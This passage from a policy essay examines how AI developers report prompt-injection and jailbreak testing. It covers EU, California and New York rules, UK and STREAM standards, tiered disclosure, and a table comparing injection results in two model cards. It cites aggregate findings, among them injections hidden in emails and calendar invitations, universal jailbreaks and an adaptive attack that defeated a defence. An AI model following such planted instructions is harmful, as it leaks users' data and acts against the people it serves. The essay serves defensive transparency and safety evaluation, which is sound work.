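Prompt injection doesn't appear in the chapter. The four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory would have to test prompt injection if its analysis linked injection to one of these risks, but the theft of one company's sales figures would probably not qualify. The public is also entitled to much less information than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce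 the risks.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that certain developers must post a report on their website before making a new frontier model available to others. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the report summarises the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, third-party evaluations, and the measures taken to reduce risk.

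These duties determine which subjects a report covers but let the developer design the attack tests. A developer could summarise its results without giving the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards. The law is also mainly about catastrophic risk, as the title of Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) indicates, so most failures of an email assistant would presumably be too small to fall under it.

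In the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers say they intend to create more transparency, but that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same sentence. The New York act requires large developers to publish safety protocols, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, and applies from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Lawmakers amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53, so it probably also leaves the design of attack tests to developers.

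### Voluntary standards

The UK's AI Security Institute is more specific about attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process, and an accompanying template turns the principles into questions for developers to answer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous people from getting access at all.
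3. Gather evidence, such as red teaming and tests on existing sets of attacks, and have third parties either collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The institute also sees value in publishing the final justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. The process covers much of the specification, including the threat model, the safeguards and the identity of the tester, but it concerns safeguards that stop users from misusing a model. In an indirect injection the user is the victim, so a developer could follow all five steps without testing how the model handles instructions planted in an email.

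*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for model documentation, comes closest to the specification in its level of detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, developers state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. If a model graded the answers, they also state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders.

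The first version of the standard applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge and leaves out red teaming, so it has no items for the number of attempts an attacker gets or whether the attacker adapts. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three model reports that predate it, partly to learn which items developers would find hard to meet.

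Attack sections should copy one item from STREAM by stating what result would have shown the developer's conclusion to be wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down before the test. A developer that had committed to delaying a release if attackers broke more than 5 of 50 scenarios could not easily decide afterwards that 6 was acceptable.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) as a draft for public comment. It covers how to manage misuse risk, a broader subject than how to report a test.

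None of these laws and standards would by itself have required the developer in the example to rewrite its sentence. A developer could combine the EU code's random samples, the British institute's threat model and STREAM's rules on grading and uncertainty, but it would still have to add the attempt counts and everything specific to indirect injection.

### Whether detail helps attackers

Most of the details in this specification are unlikely to show attackers where to aim, though a developer may object that they would. An attacker gains nothing from learning that the test had 50 scenarios or that the judge had a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. The worst scenario and the known gaps could help an attacker, because they point to weaknesses. Details of how a safeguard works can help too, as Nasr and colleagues found with the defence MELON, but their attacker already succeeded 76 percent of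 the time without those details, so keeping them secret protected little.

Tiered disclosure would deal with the sensitive items. The public would get every row of the specification, with attacks described only by kind. Qualified outsiders, such as a regulator or a government institute, would also get the attack texts, the results for each scenario and the safeguard settings. McCaslin and colleagues similarly propose that an independent third party see the details a developer has to withhold and contribute a statement to the published report. Under the EU code, too, the AI Office normally receives the full report and the public receives a summary.

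Google found that Gemini 2.5 was much more vulnerable to injections in calendar invitations than to those in emails. Criminals could use that finding to target calendars, but companies need to know about it so that they can restrict what their assistants do with invitations. It would help if the developer gave the details to the restricted tier at once and published the kind of attack after a fixed period.

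The EU code sets a precedent for the length of the delay. A signatory can't delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days, except in rare cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

A delay "until fixed" would work badly for universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute found new ones in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, so the developer might never be able to call the problem fixed. In such cases the public tier should include that testers succeeded, how long they took and what access they had, but not the method. Readers of the GPT-5.6 findings got roughly this information, which gave them a far better idea of the risk than publishing nothing would have.

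Tiering has the weakness, under any format, that the public has to trust that the people in the restricted tier looked carefully and were free to object. Their statement should therefore list the documents they saw, how much time they had and any disagreement with the developer. As a rough guide to how much time is enough, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code.

### Whether candour is punished

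Developers also fear, with some reason, that a company that discloses its results will look worse than one that doesn't. VentureBeat could lead with the 31.5 percent rate for Claude Opus 4.8 only because Anthropic had published it. Journalists had no such figure to quote for a competitor that published nothing.

McCaslin and colleagues point to industries in which withholding information eventually did more harm than disclosing it would have. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug's withdrawal, while many patients were exposed to heart risks. But a developer deciding what to publish at a launch next month may reasonably care more about the immediate press coverage.

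A fixed format reduces the penalty because it makes missing results visible. Someone comparing two sections would see 31.5 percent in one and "not reported" in the other, and might well distrust the second more. STREAM adds another incentive because third parties can use it to grade a developer's reporting separately from the results, so a company with a vulnerable model could still earn a high grade for its documentation.

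Neither remedy works on a developer that ignores the format. Buyers have some power over such a developer because they can make the completed table a condition of their contracts, but legislators have more. California's law already applies to developers whether or not they volunteer results, and New York's will from 1 January 2027. The objection is still partly right for now, but much of the disadvantage of going first would disappear if both laws also required developers to state attempts, safeguards and judge error.

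### A summary box for long cards

The prompt-injection results in the Opus 5 card begin on page 71. Most readers will stop at the executive summary, where Anthropic reports large gains in resistance to prompt injection but gives no rate. In the overview of the Astra card, OpenAI likewise calls its model significantly more robust than Sol without giving a figure.

A box of standard fields at the front of the card would help. The table below fills in these fields for the main indirect injection test that each company ran itself. "Not given" means the developer's written description of the test omits the information.

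| Line in the box | Claude Opus 5, browser | GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Claude Cowork with auto mode, thinking on | Safeguards not given |
| Attacker | Professional red teamers, probably working against an older model | GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI also used in training |
| Size of test | 129 scenarios, ten attempts at each | Not given |
| Successful attempts | 0% | 0.21% |
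| Scenarios broken | 0 (upper limit 2.3%) | Not given |
| Without safeguards | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | Not given |
| Harmless work blocked | Not given | Not given |
| Who ran the test | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The upper limit for Opus 5 is calculated from the published counts, and everything else comes from the companies. The box shows that zero and 0.21 percent are not comparable, which a reader of two separate launch announcements could easily miss. It also shows that neither company reports how much work is lost because of its resistance to injection.

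Developers could easily abuse the box if they could choose which test to put in it. Opus 5's browser results with auto mode are excellent, but without safeguards an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios. Requiring the box to show the worst surface would not solve this, because which surface is worst depends on the measure. Without safeguards, the browser has the highest success rate per attempt, while coding has the largest share of broken scenarios. The box should therefore have a column for every surface. For Opus 5 that would be three columns, which would still fit on a page.

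To check whether the box helps readers, developers could also give some deployers the box and others the full chapter, then ask both groups how many leaks to expect from 100 planted emails. If the first group's estimates were no more accurate, the box would need different lines.

### Keeping the section up to date

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had made six entries in its change log by the end of the month. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. It put a dated note both in the log and next to the table, so readers who go straight to the scores will also see the correction.

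The entry omits the old scores and the nature of the mistake, so someone who quoted the first version can't tell from the log how wrong it was. An entry from 9 September records that OpenAI removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion, but readers may reasonably want to see it. OpenAI handled a third change better. When it updated some of its tests of Astra's conduct, it left a note in the main text and put the new results in an appendix. None of the six entries concerns the prompt injection rates, so those still stand as first published.

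The Opus 5 card has a different kind of gap, the bug bounty results that Anthropic promised to add later. Anthropic was right to mention the missing test, but it gave no date, so readers can't tell whether the results are overdue. A pending entry should name the test, who will run it and when to expect the results. If the test doesn't take place, the developer should say so in the log instead of deleting the entry.

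The EU code has stricter rules for the reports that go to the AI Office. A signatory must generally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a version number, a date and an explanation of each change. It must also update the report if new developments seriously undermine the original tests. This second rule matters especially for attack success rates, because a new attack can make a published rate obsolete even if the developer has changed nothing.

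For the invented email assistant, a complete entry might read as follows:

> On 14 September 2026, the developer corrected the success rate for planted emails with safeguards on from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. The program that checks the outbox had missed messages scheduled for later. People had reviewed 600 attempts scored as failures, but all 600 happened to be scored correctly, so the review did not reveal the error. The developer rescored the same 1,000 attempts and found seven more successes, including one in a scenario previously listed as having none. The model and its safeguards have not changed.
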